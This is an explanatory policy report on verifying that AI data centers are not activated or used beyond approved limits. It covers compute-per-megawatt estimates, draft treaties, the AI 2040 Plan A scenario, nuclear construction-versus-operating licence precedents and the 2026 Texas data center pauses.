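# Verifying that AI data centers are not switched on or used beyond what was approved

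## What counts as activating an AI data center?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that create and run artificial intelligence models. The computers use specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which need so much electricity that companies state a site's size in megawatts (MW) rather than floor area. In June 2026 the largest was xAI's Colossus 2, with about 946 MW for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company statements.

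A government could permit the construction of an AI data center separately from its operation. A construction approval covers the building, its power supply and its cooling. An activation approval is a further permission to run computing equipment there, up to a stated size and for stated uses. The operator (the company or state that runs the site) would have to show that it was keeping to the activation approval, and a verifier (a regulator, an inspectorate or another state) would have to decide whether to believe it. Both need to know what counts as activation. Most simply, it is when a finished site begins computing, but a site gets there through several stages, sometimes years apart, and reasonable people could choose almost any of them as the point of activation.

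### What the computers do

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets or improves those numbers by running huge amounts of data through the model and correcting them a little each time. Inference is the use of an existing model to produce answers. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP (floating-point operations). *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros) for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 3.5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 3.

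The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large cooling units outside the building.

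Two networks in a data center matter for verification. One links the racks to each other. During training, thousands of chips each process their own share of the data and must keep combining their results over this network. Ghosh and colleagues note that trouble on it can leave chips idle for several seconds. The other network connects the racks to the outside world and carries users' requests and the model's answers. It carries very little traffic per user, because a leading model writes only about 100 words a second. A site with a weak link between its racks would struggle to train a large model, but it could still answer questions if each copy of the model fitted into one rack or a few.

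### From an empty building to a running model

A site starts as a shell, with foundations, walls, a roof and empty halls. Sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to first operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), though xAI reportedly put up its Colossus 1 site in 122 days. The shell accounts for only about 6 to 8 percent of the total cost, an estimate that combines two sources. *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) reports that the developer Digital Realty spends 20 to 25 percent of its construction budget on the shell. The cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts construction at $12 billion per gigawatt of computing power and the servers and networks at another $26 billion. A shell does no computing, so there is no activity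 to reverse, and from above it could be mistaken for a warehouse.

Connecting the power is often the slowest stage. It adds a substation, transformers and backup generators, and the cooling equipment goes in around the same time. The typical wait for a grid connection in the United States was 12 to 18 months in 2022 and is now four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*. Developers can avoid this wait by installing gas turbines on the site, which Ghosh and colleagues say take 18 to 24 months to obtain, compared with 36 to 52 months for a main transformer. A site without a grid connection may therefore still have power. An operator can cut the supply in seconds by opening a circuit breaker, and can restore it nearly as fast. Removing a transformer would be much harder to reverse, because a replacement could take years to arrive.

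Workers then fit out the halls, bring in the racks of chips and cable them together. Epoch AI allows 150 days by default for this work, from a finished roof to first operation, and if there are no signs of cooling and power by then, it waits for them. This stage accounts for about two thirds of the cost. People can reverse it by unplugging the racks and trucking them away, but a verifier then has to track the chips to wherever they go.

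Once the racks are in place, switching one on takes perhaps minutes, though testing thousands of them takes longer. Powered chips may not be doing useful work, since engineers run diagnostic programs on them and even idle chips draw some current. Epoch AI found that companies disagree about when a site becomes "operational". Some use the word from the day the site draws operating power, and others only from the day its computing clusters come online. An approval that didn't define "operational" could lead to the same disagreement.

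Then the chips start real work. An operator can stop a job almost at once, but cannot take back what it has already produced. For example, a trained model's weights are a file that anyone who holds it can copy to another site. The equipment from every earlier stage, by contrast, stays where it is until somebody moves it.

The last stage is a particular kind of work, such as training a new model or using an existing one to answer questions, which is called inference. Ghosh and colleagues point out that training and inference often happen in separate facilities with different hardware, so some sites suit one much better than the other. A third kind of work is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a task. But many AI chips can do all three, and switching between them takes only a change of software, which may take minutes and leaves the building unchanged.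 The stages therefore shrink from years to months to minutes as the site gets closer to the work that a government might care about most.

The buildings on a large campus do not all reach the same stage at once. Epoch AI's record of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for 24 March 2026 lists two buildings in operation, two that looked complete but were not fully operational, a fifth still under light construction and a sixth without its cooling units. An approval to activate "the Abilene site" on that date would have been too vague to be useful, and would have had to name buildings, or even halls.

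### How much computing 100 megawatts can run

A site's electrical capacity roughly limits how much computing it can do. Chips are commonly compared in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI sets this at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. *Article II*, the definitions section of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty on AI, uses 0.990 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. The figures differ because the H100 works half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so anyone who writes a limit in FLOP (floating-point operations) has to specify how many bits the numbers have.

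Take a site with 100 MW in total and chips like those at Abilene in March 2026. The conversion goes as follows.

- Cooling and other overheads use part of the supply. Abilene had 288 MW in total for 206 MW of computing equipment, a ratio of 1.4, so a 100 MW site has about 71 MW for computing.
- Abilene's 206 MW supported an estimated 254,674 H100-equivalents, or about 1,240 per megawatt. At that rate, 71 MW runs roughly 88,000.
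- Multiplied by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and by the 86,400 seconds in a day, that gives a theoretical maximum of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day.
- Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they reach 40 percent of the maximum, which is an assumption and not a measurement, the site does about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

At that pace the site would match the training run of GPT-4 in three and a half days and that of Grok 3 in about two months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). The 100 MW site would reach that level in four hours. With 16-bit numbers, each of these times would double.

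The weakest part of the calculation is the number of H100-equivalents per megawatt, which depends on the chip. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, giving about 785 chips per megawatt of computing power. Huawei's chips provide less computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW at a site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 199,000 on 237 MW at a site in Nebraska, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. The table applies these rates to the same 100 MW site, with the same overhead of 1.4 and the same 40 percent.

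| Chips | H100-equivalents per MW of computing power | H100-equivalents at a 100 MW site | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, as at Horinger | 480 | 34,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Actual Nvidia H100s | 785 | 56,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Google, as at Omaha in 2026 | 840 | 60,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Nvidia, as at Abilene in March 2026 | 1,240 | 88,000 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Google, as projected for Omaha in 2028 | 2,290 | 163,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

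The same electricity supply can support amounts of computing that differ nearly fivefold. At Omaha, power would grow by two thirds while computing grew four and a half times. A cap in megawatts therefore allows more computing each time the operator replaces old chips with new ones. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

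### Finished buildings that do not run

Some data centers already stand unused after they are built, for reasons unrelated to AI policy. In November 2025, two large data centers in Santa Clara, California, were vacant. Digital Realty had applied to build one of them in 2019, but six years later the four-story, 430,000-square-foot building was still an empty shell because the city's utility could not yet supply all the power it needed. Stack Infrastructure's 48 MW building nearby was in a similar position. The utility was spending $450 million on upgrades that it expected to finish in 2028.

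Calling these buildings "unpowered" is too simple, though. Gittelsohn and Ma report that Stack's brochure offered 12 MW for immediate lease, and that Digital Realty spoke of obtaining the "remaining" power for its own 48 MW. Twelve megawatts is small compared with Colossus 2, but with chips like Abilene's it could run nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents, and the treaty draft that MIRI describes would cover any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The Santa Clara buildings also serve a market of ordinary cloud customers who want computers close by. They are dual-use capacity, meaning computing equipment or power supply that could go to AI or to something else, and little about the shell settles which.

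A larger and more complicated case is in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Vantage Data Centers is building four data centers for Oracle and OpenAI. By September 2026, two of the buildings were enclosed and workers were installing equipment in parts of them, according to TechRadar's *‘A meaningful risk’*. The high-voltage line meant to supply the campus had not been approved. The grid company, American Transmission Company (ATC), had applied for approval in September 2025 and then filed 564 more documents that changed routes and costs. In August 2026 the state's utility regulator withdrew its finding that the application was complete. Such a finding starts a 180-day period for a decision, as the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Statement on Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project* (2026) explains. The regulator issued its final order on 10 September, and ATC filed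 again that month, according to Kiefer's *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center* (2026). In late October, NPR's *An inside look at the massive data center tearing a Wisconsin community* (2026) still described a site under construction.

The stages overlapped. Equipment was going into some buildings while others had no roof, and all of this happened before a decision on the main power supply. The power will also arrive in increments. Vantage had asked about receiving roughly 310 MW during 2027, slightly more than Abilene's entire supply in March 2026. The eventual total is 1.3 GW, of which 902 MW is for computing. TechRadar puts partial service at about June 2028 and full service at about April 2029 if the review runs long.

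These two cases show that companies will build a data center, and even begin to equip it, before they know when it can run. They don't show how long companies would leave the far more expensive chips idle. They also don't test an activation approval, because the owners wanted to run these buildings but were unable to. A verifier would be dealing with an owner who is able to run a building but isn't allowed to.

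### What an activation approval could limit

The simplest approval either allows the whole site to run or forbids it. To check that a site is not running, a verifier would look for missing chips, open breakers, unbroken seals, or the absence of any large flow of electricity and heat. The approval would still have to specify which stage of activation it forbids. Installing chips takes weeks or months of visible work, but if the approval forbids only switching them on, the operator may keep a fully equipped site ready and could violate the approval within minutes. The approval would also have to allow for lighting, maintenance and cooling tests.

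An approval could instead limit how much runs, say one building out of four or 20,000 H100-equivalents out of 88,000. An electricity meter helps to check this but isn't enough, because of the fivefold spread between chips. The verifier also needs to count the chips and identify their models, check both against the operator's declaration, and get some assurance that the chips above the limit are off. Power draw can also understate a site's capacity. The sites that Epoch AI tracks typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, so a site drawing 70 MW could be a 70 MW site at full capacity or a 100 MW site on an ordinary day.

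Verifying limits on the kind of work requires information about the computation itself, since the same chips using the same power can do permitted or forbidden work. The verifier could use records of traffic on the two networks, logs of which jobs ran, or the chance to repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. The draft treaty limits both the kind and the amount of work. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring, and further training of an existing model would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to check such thresholds by tracking AI chips and verifying what they do. The owner of the chips may not be able to vouch for this work if another company runs it. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

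Finally, an approval could expire. Verifying a time limit requires either dated evidence that the site stopped on time or a permit built into the chips that lapses unless renewed. If the limit is also meant to cap how much the site can produce, it requires a running total of the computation done during the approval period. A 30-day approval for the 100 MW site would allow up to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half the compute used to train Grok 3 and more than eight times that used for GPT-4.

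## Why allow a facility to be built before deciding whether it may run?

A large data center takes years to build, and opinions about which uses of AI are safe change much faster. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a big AI site takes about 24 months to go from announcement to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A regulator who settles everything at the start has to guess what AI will be able to do by the time the site opens.

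That guess could easily be wrong. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, because it feared people would use it for hacking and terrorism. It lifted the ban once Anthropic had promised extra safeguards, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Officials issuing a building permit two years earlier could not have foreseen either decision.

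Technical limits also become outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. If a construction approval fixed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and the site opened two years later, the limit would allow models as capable as those that needed about nine times as much computation when it was set. A separate activation approval lets the government set the limit when the site is ready. The MIRI draft would also let the head of its technical body change limits immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, before member states had to agree.

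Another argument is that a finished building preserves the option of running the site. If the government approves operation, the owner can start within months instead of waiting two years, and if it refuses, the building and its power supply are still there for later. Switching off chips doesn't destroy them either. The MIRI draft relies on this, since it would keep chips off wherever inspectors can't yet check their use and allow them to restart once the inspection methods are good enough.

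The wait might be fairly short. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system meant to be installed quickly in existing data centers. It uses network taps, which copy the data passing through cables, and reruns declared work. New sites could include such equipment from the start, and a government could make this a condition of approving construction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects the equipment to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

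### What two proposals would let people build and run

The two most detailed plans for controlling AI computing both allow a lot of capacity to exist and then restrict how it is used. Both have to distinguish between having a data center and using it, although neither does so with a pair of permits like the ones described here.

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. The aim is to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and check each other's compliance.

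The MIRI draft sets no cap on data center construction. It says countries may even have to build more space, because within 120 days they would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track them, though the agreement's governing council could cap annual production.

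The limits on use are much tighter. Owners could run existing AI models, do work unrelated to AI, and train small models, up to 10²² FLOP, without asking anyone. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to submit their training code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger training runs would be illegal, with exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

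Sixteen H100s running at 50 percent of their maximum 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule but would struggle to break the ban. The 100 MW site in the previous section has 5,500 times as many H100-equivalents and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within hours. At a site like that, the agreement depends almost entirely on what inspectors can learn about how the chips are used.

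The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, takes a different approach and recommends a course it calls Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040 and use the time to make it safe. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses new training. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that the leading companies publish their methods.

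Construction continues on a huge scale. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) calculates from the project's own growth rates that total computing capacity grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, all the chips go to licensed data centers that the other country's auditors can inspect. Companies may train new models there and sell access to them, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of top human experts for some years.

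One reason to build so much under an agreement to slow down is that Plan A does not expect the agreement to last forever, and aims to make progress on safety while it lasts. Plan A also warns that secret projects gain on legal ones the longer the legal ones stand still. More computing power may also help with safety. Forethought, though critical of the plan, accepts that developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable text, while developers short of chips might turn to smaller models whose reasoning people can't follow.

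In case the agreement fails, the plan would have China put its new data centers in Canada and the United States put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. If it did fail, each owner would destroy its chips rather than lose them. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that this is meant to return everyone roughly to where they stood before the deal.

Plan A is much vaguer than the MIRI draft about who decides what may run. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, cites an episode in the scenario where a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and shout at each other until China gives way. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The plan describes in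 detail what happens if somebody cheats but barely defines cheating, and an activation approval would need both.

### The case for limiting supply instead

The main objection to building first is that if an agreement collapses, everyone starts racing again with whatever they have built in the meantime, including capacity that was idle or restricted. Forethought compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

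The worry is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing would make this about five times as fast. With 100 times as much, it would go 25 times as fast, so a year of progress would take two weeks. By 2040 it would take about a day, and more companies and countries would own enough chips to try. A reply on the authors' behalf under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at around 50 percent.

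MIRI accepts a version of this objection to its own draft. It estimates that if countries dismantled both their AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. It would still keep the chips, because it values what existing AI can do and thinks inspectors can track the hardware.

This objection is strongest when the chips are already installed. A finished shell with power and cooling can't train anything without them, and a government that wanted to break an agreement would still have to find tens of thousands of chips. But the shell removes most of the two-year wait, so allowing it is safe only if somebody controls the chips.

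A related worry is that nobody will keep valuable equipment idle for long. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against any order to destroy data centers. Owners could also go to court. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that American data centers are private property and that courts decide property claims. A company that built with a government's permission but then couldn't get permission to run would have an obvious grievance.

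Forethought therefore argues that governments would keep more options open by first stopping hardware growth and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If that turned out to be a mistake, they could allow more chips later, though this would take a while. If they built first and then found that they couldn't verify how the sites were used, they would have to destroy a great many data centers and chip factories, which people would be very reluctant to do. Forethought admits the drawback that software advances are more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

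Holding off on construction is easier to reverse than letting everyone build, since it sets an owner back two years, while letting everyone build creates a group of companies with strong reasons to oppose the government. I think Forethought is right about demolition, but an activation approval only requires a site to stay off. That would be easier for governments to order but also easier for owners to undo, so the case for building first depends on verification. Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, takes a similar view. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, he thinks building more data centers is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern and both verification and the destruction of the data centers after a collapse are reliable.

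Some critics would rather restrict the supply of computing. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario proposes "Plan A*", which keeps much of Plan A but heavily limits that supply instead of building many data centers. The commenter thinks that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to restrict supply, including export controls and caps on chip production.

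Supply limits are easier to verify than limits on use, because very few factories make advanced AI chips and counting what leaves them is simpler than working out what millions of chips are doing. But a production cap does nothing about chips that already exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't consider supply limits enough on their own, and would combine them with chip tracking and limits built into the hardware.

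The bluntest alternative is to halt construction. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is unlikely to take effect and argue that it would give authoritarian countries the lead in AI. But they describe the opposition to data centers as a genuine political groundswell, driven by worries about energy prices, the environment and jobs.

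A construction halt would be easy to check, because a large building site is visible for a year or more before anything runs. It would also keep owners from spending money on sites that they may never get to use. But existing sites could keep training models, and their owners could replace old chips with better ones, so that computing grew much faster than electrical power, as Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site. A halt might slow such growth without affecting the work that a government was worried about.

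A halt in one country also pushes investment elsewhere, and a slow activation approval could do the same. The Carnegie study ranks the United States second of ten countries by the returns a data center would earn, but fifth with a one-year delay.

### What a year of idleness costs

An owner would push harder for permission the more money an idle site loses. A rough calculation shows that this loss depends mostly on whether the owner has already bought the chips.

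Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW site in the United States worth about $10 billion over its life. They found that a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled. Most of the loss comes from receiving the money later. At their 6 percent discount rate, delaying $10 billion by one year reduces its value by about $570 million. In their model, the delay also postpones buying the chips, so the estimate applies to an owner who hasn't bought any yet.

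The table compares the cases for a 100 MW site, which would have 71 MW of computing power at Abilene's ratio. At Epoch AI's prices, the building with its power and cooling costs about $850 million, and the chips, servers and networks cost about $1.85 billion. The table assumes that this equipment loses 30 percent of its value in a year because, according to Astral Codex Ten, the price of chips for a given amount of computing falls that fast. It leaves out upkeep and taxes on the idle site.

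| Cost of one idle year, in $ millions | Nothing built | Built, no chips | Built, chips installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits arrive a year late | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| 6% return forgone on the building | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 6% return forgone on the chips | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| Chips lose 30% of their value | 0 | 0 | 560 |
| **Total** | **550** | **600** | **1,270** |

An owner with installed chips loses about twice as much as one with an empty building. This may be an underestimate, because it assumes the owner can sell the old chips at market value and buy new ones. An owner who has to keep the chips and replace them on the original schedule loses a whole year of sales. The Carnegie study estimates sales at nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or up to $2.4 billion over the year before subtracting running costs. These estimates are less certain than those for costs, because they depend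 on what customers will pay for computing.

An empty building is the cheap case, costing only about $50 million a year more to hold than having built nothing. The owner could start perhaps five months after getting permission, if chips were available, instead of after 24. Those 19 months are worth about $870 million at the Carnegie rate. If permission never came and the building had no other use, the owner would lose the $850 million spent on it plus some interest. So building first makes sense if the owner thinks permission is at least slightly more likely than not, or at lower odds if ordinary cloud customers could use the building instead.

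A government could therefore reduce the pressure on itself by deciding on activation before the owner orders chips. This fits how companies build today, because chips usually arrive last, but it may get harder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that longer contracts could fix delivery dates in advance, in which case chips might sit in warehouses while a site waits for power. Stored chips would lose value as fast as chips installed in an inactive data center.

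Leaving a building empty also does little to limit the world's supply of AI chips. Unless somebody caps production, the chips that one owner doesn't buy will go to another, perhaps in a country that doesn't require approval to switch on a data center.

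## How do existing laws separate permission to build from permission to operate?

Nuclear power is the clearest precedent. Since 1954, American law has required a company to get a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. The federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), usually makes the two decisions years apart, and granting the permit doesn't commit it to granting the licence.

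### How a reactor gets permission to run

To get a construction permit, a company submits a preliminary safety analysis that describes the site, the main features of the design and the accidents it has planned for. NRC staff review the analysis and the plant's environmental effects, and an independent committee of experts gives advice. The NRC holds a hearing even if nobody objects. The design doesn't have to be complete, and the company may leave some safety questions open if it has a research program that should answer them before the plant is finished.

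NRC inspectors visit during construction. Later the company submits a final analysis of the plant as built, its operating limits, staff training and emergency plans. The NRC then decides whether the company built what the permit described and whether the plant can run without endangering the public. People who live nearby can ask for another hearing. An operating licence sets a maximum power level, lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed.

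In 2026 the NRC gave TerraPower a construction permit for a 345 MW reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, but the company can't run the reactor until it gets an operating licence. TerraPower had already started on the non-nuclear parts of the plant in 2024, because that work didn't need the NRC's permit. A law on data centers would also have to say which work counts as construction.

Utilities disliked the two-step process because they could spend billions of dollars on a plant and then have to argue about its safety again. In 1989 the NRC added an alternative, the combined licence, which grants permission to build and permission to operate together. The permission to operate takes effect only after the plant passes inspections and tests. The NRC sets these, and the criteria for passing them, before construction.

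Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, was the first to go through this process. Its 2012 licence listed 875 items, which later amendments consolidated into 398. The owner reported each item as complete, and NRC staff reviewed the reports and inspected a sample of the work. Workers could not load the fuel until the NRC confirmed, in August 2022, that the plant had met all the criteria. They loaded it that October, and commercial operation began in July 2023. Opponents could ask for a hearing before fuel loading, but only about whether the plant met the criteria.

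A combined licence gives the owner more certainty by limiting the government's freedom to change its mind. For AI, that freedom is the main reason to separate the two approvals. But a government could settle some questions in advance, such as how inspectors will count the chips and which meters the operator must install. It could promise not to reopen those questions, and decide how much computing to allow, and for what, only when the site is ready.

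Fuel loading is also a convenient point to stop a plant, because it takes days, inspectors can watch it, and a reactor can't run without it. The closest equivalent at a data center is chip delivery, since switching the chips on is much quicker and harder to see.

### Two finished plants that never ran commercially

Austria finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf in 1978. Parliament passed a law to put it into operation and then held a referendum on the law. On 5 November 1978, 50.5 percent of voters rejected it, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month. The owners kept the plant ready to start until 1985 in case the ban was lifted. By then it had cost about 14 billion schillings (roughly €1 billion). Since the reactor had never run, it wasn't radioactive, and people could later take spare parts from it and train engineers inside it.

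Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, was a more expensive failure. The Long Island Lighting Company began building it in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required emergency plans for the area around each plant. In 1983, with the plant nearly complete, Suffolk County concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in the planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

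The NRC allowed the company to test the reactor anyway, at up to 5 percent of full power, while the dispute continued. The state and the county sued to stop the tests and lost. In 1989 the company agreed to hand the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, to the state for $1 in return for higher electricity rates. The NRC granted a full-power licence that April, but nobody ever used it.

The tests produced only about as much energy as two days at full power, but they made the reactor and its fuel radioactive. The state therefore had to dismantle Shoreham as a nuclear site, which took until 1994 and cost about $186 million. It also had to pay a Pennsylvania utility to take the fuel.

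Testing a data center doesn't contaminate anything, so the chips are as easy to remove afterwards as before. The risk is that the operator does useful work and calls it a test. Under Shoreham's 5 percent limit, the 100 MW site from the first section could in just over three days reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. A limit on total operations wouldn't work either, because testing every chip at full speed for a single day could use nearly three quarters as many operations as training GPT-4 did. An approval would instead have to control which programs the operator runs during tests and what data it brings to the site.

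Austrian voters, not the nuclear regulator, stopped Zwentendorf, and a county and a state stopped Shoreham over the NRC's objections. The NRC has found it hard to refuse a finished plant. In 1984 one of its licensing boards denied a licence to the Byron plant in Illinois because of doubts about construction quality, but the owner appealed, did more inspections and got the licence later that year. A separate activation approval gives a regulator the legal power to refuse, but the regulator may still be reluctant to use it once a facility is built.

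### Permissions that a finished data center already needs

An American data center needs several permissions before it can run normally, including an air permit for its generators, whether they are backup diesel engines or a gas plant that supplies the whole site. Truthout's *Texas Is Fast Tracking AI Data Center Construction Using a Permitting Loophole* explains that a major source of pollution normally needs environmental reviews, consultation with neighbors and a permit before construction. Texas has allowed some data centers, including OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, to start with minor permits, which regulators grant quickly and often without the public knowing.

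Air permits don't delay the rest of the construction. In Shackelford County, Texas, Vantage is putting up all ten buildings of a campus for OpenAI with a permit for less than half the power they need, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. Some companies don't wait for the permit. Cleanview's satellite analysis found that SpaceX began installing gas turbines near Brownsville before it had one, and operators in Memphis and New Jersey have run generators without permits.

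A site that uses the public grid also needs the utility's approval to energize, meaning to begin drawing power. This approval is easier to enforce than an air permit because the utility controls the connection. It does little to stop a site with its own power plant.

Local officials also inspect a new building's fire protection, exits and wiring before they issue a certificate of occupancy. Under the model building code that most American cities follow, nobody may use the building without that certificate. Officials can issue a temporary certificate for part of a building, much as an activation approval might cover one hall at a time. The certificate names a class of use, and the owner needs a new certificate to change the class. But the code puts "electronic data processing" in the same class as ordinary offices, so an owner could switch from hosting websites to training AI models under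 the same certificate.

None of these permissions depends on what the computers do. A government could use them to keep a whole site switched off, but not to allow one kind of computing and forbid another.

### Texas holds back the last approval

In August 2026, Texas began withholding permission to energize from data centers that were otherwise almost ready. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of planned data centers on 3 August, amid concern about their power and water use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, responded the same day. It paused approvals to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). Seventeen of these sites, whose demand would eventually reach 6,608 MW, had completed every other ERCOT step. ERCOT's general counsel called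 approval to energize the "last gate", according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

The order applied to fewer data centers than it appeared to. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) described it as covering all data centers waiting for a connection, regardless of size or whether they were for AI, cryptocurrency or cloud storage. But ERCOT said it had no authority to stop sites below 75 MW, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The pause also didn't cover sites building their own power plants or parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* (2026) noted that data centers already running could continue to operate.

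The size threshold left a large gap. ERCOT counted 157 planned data centers and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 MW, with a combined demand of 8,766 MW. That is more than the combined demand of the 17 large sites at the last approval stage, although many of the smaller ones may be further from completion. With chips like those at Abilene, a 74 MW site could run about 65,000 H100-equivalents. A company could also split a large project into several smaller ones, so an activation rule would have to add up the demand of sites that share an owner or a network.

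On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) said it had stopped issuing air and water permits for data centers, but two watchdog groups then found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). TCEQ said it had suspended the permits in question. It then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

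Construction also continued, according to Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. The Houston Chronicle checked 14 projects against state records and satellite images and found progress at six or more. Some developers relied on permits that TCEQ hadn't suspended, and others had no active permits. The companies said they had complied, and some said TCEQ had told them they could continue while its public records listed their permits as suspended. If that is true, an outsider who checked the records would have reported a violation where there wasn't one, so a verifier needs a complete, up-to-date register of approvals.

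TCEQ was issuing permits again by 16 November. The grid pause appears to have lasted longer. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised during her campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

Core Scientific, which builds and leases out data centers, had to plan around both pauses. In July 2026 it agreed to provide the chipmaker AMD with about 530 MW at five sites. It is leasing two of those sites, in Pecos and Hunt County, Texas, directly to AMD, according to the call transcript in StatementDog's *Core Scientific Inc (CORZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

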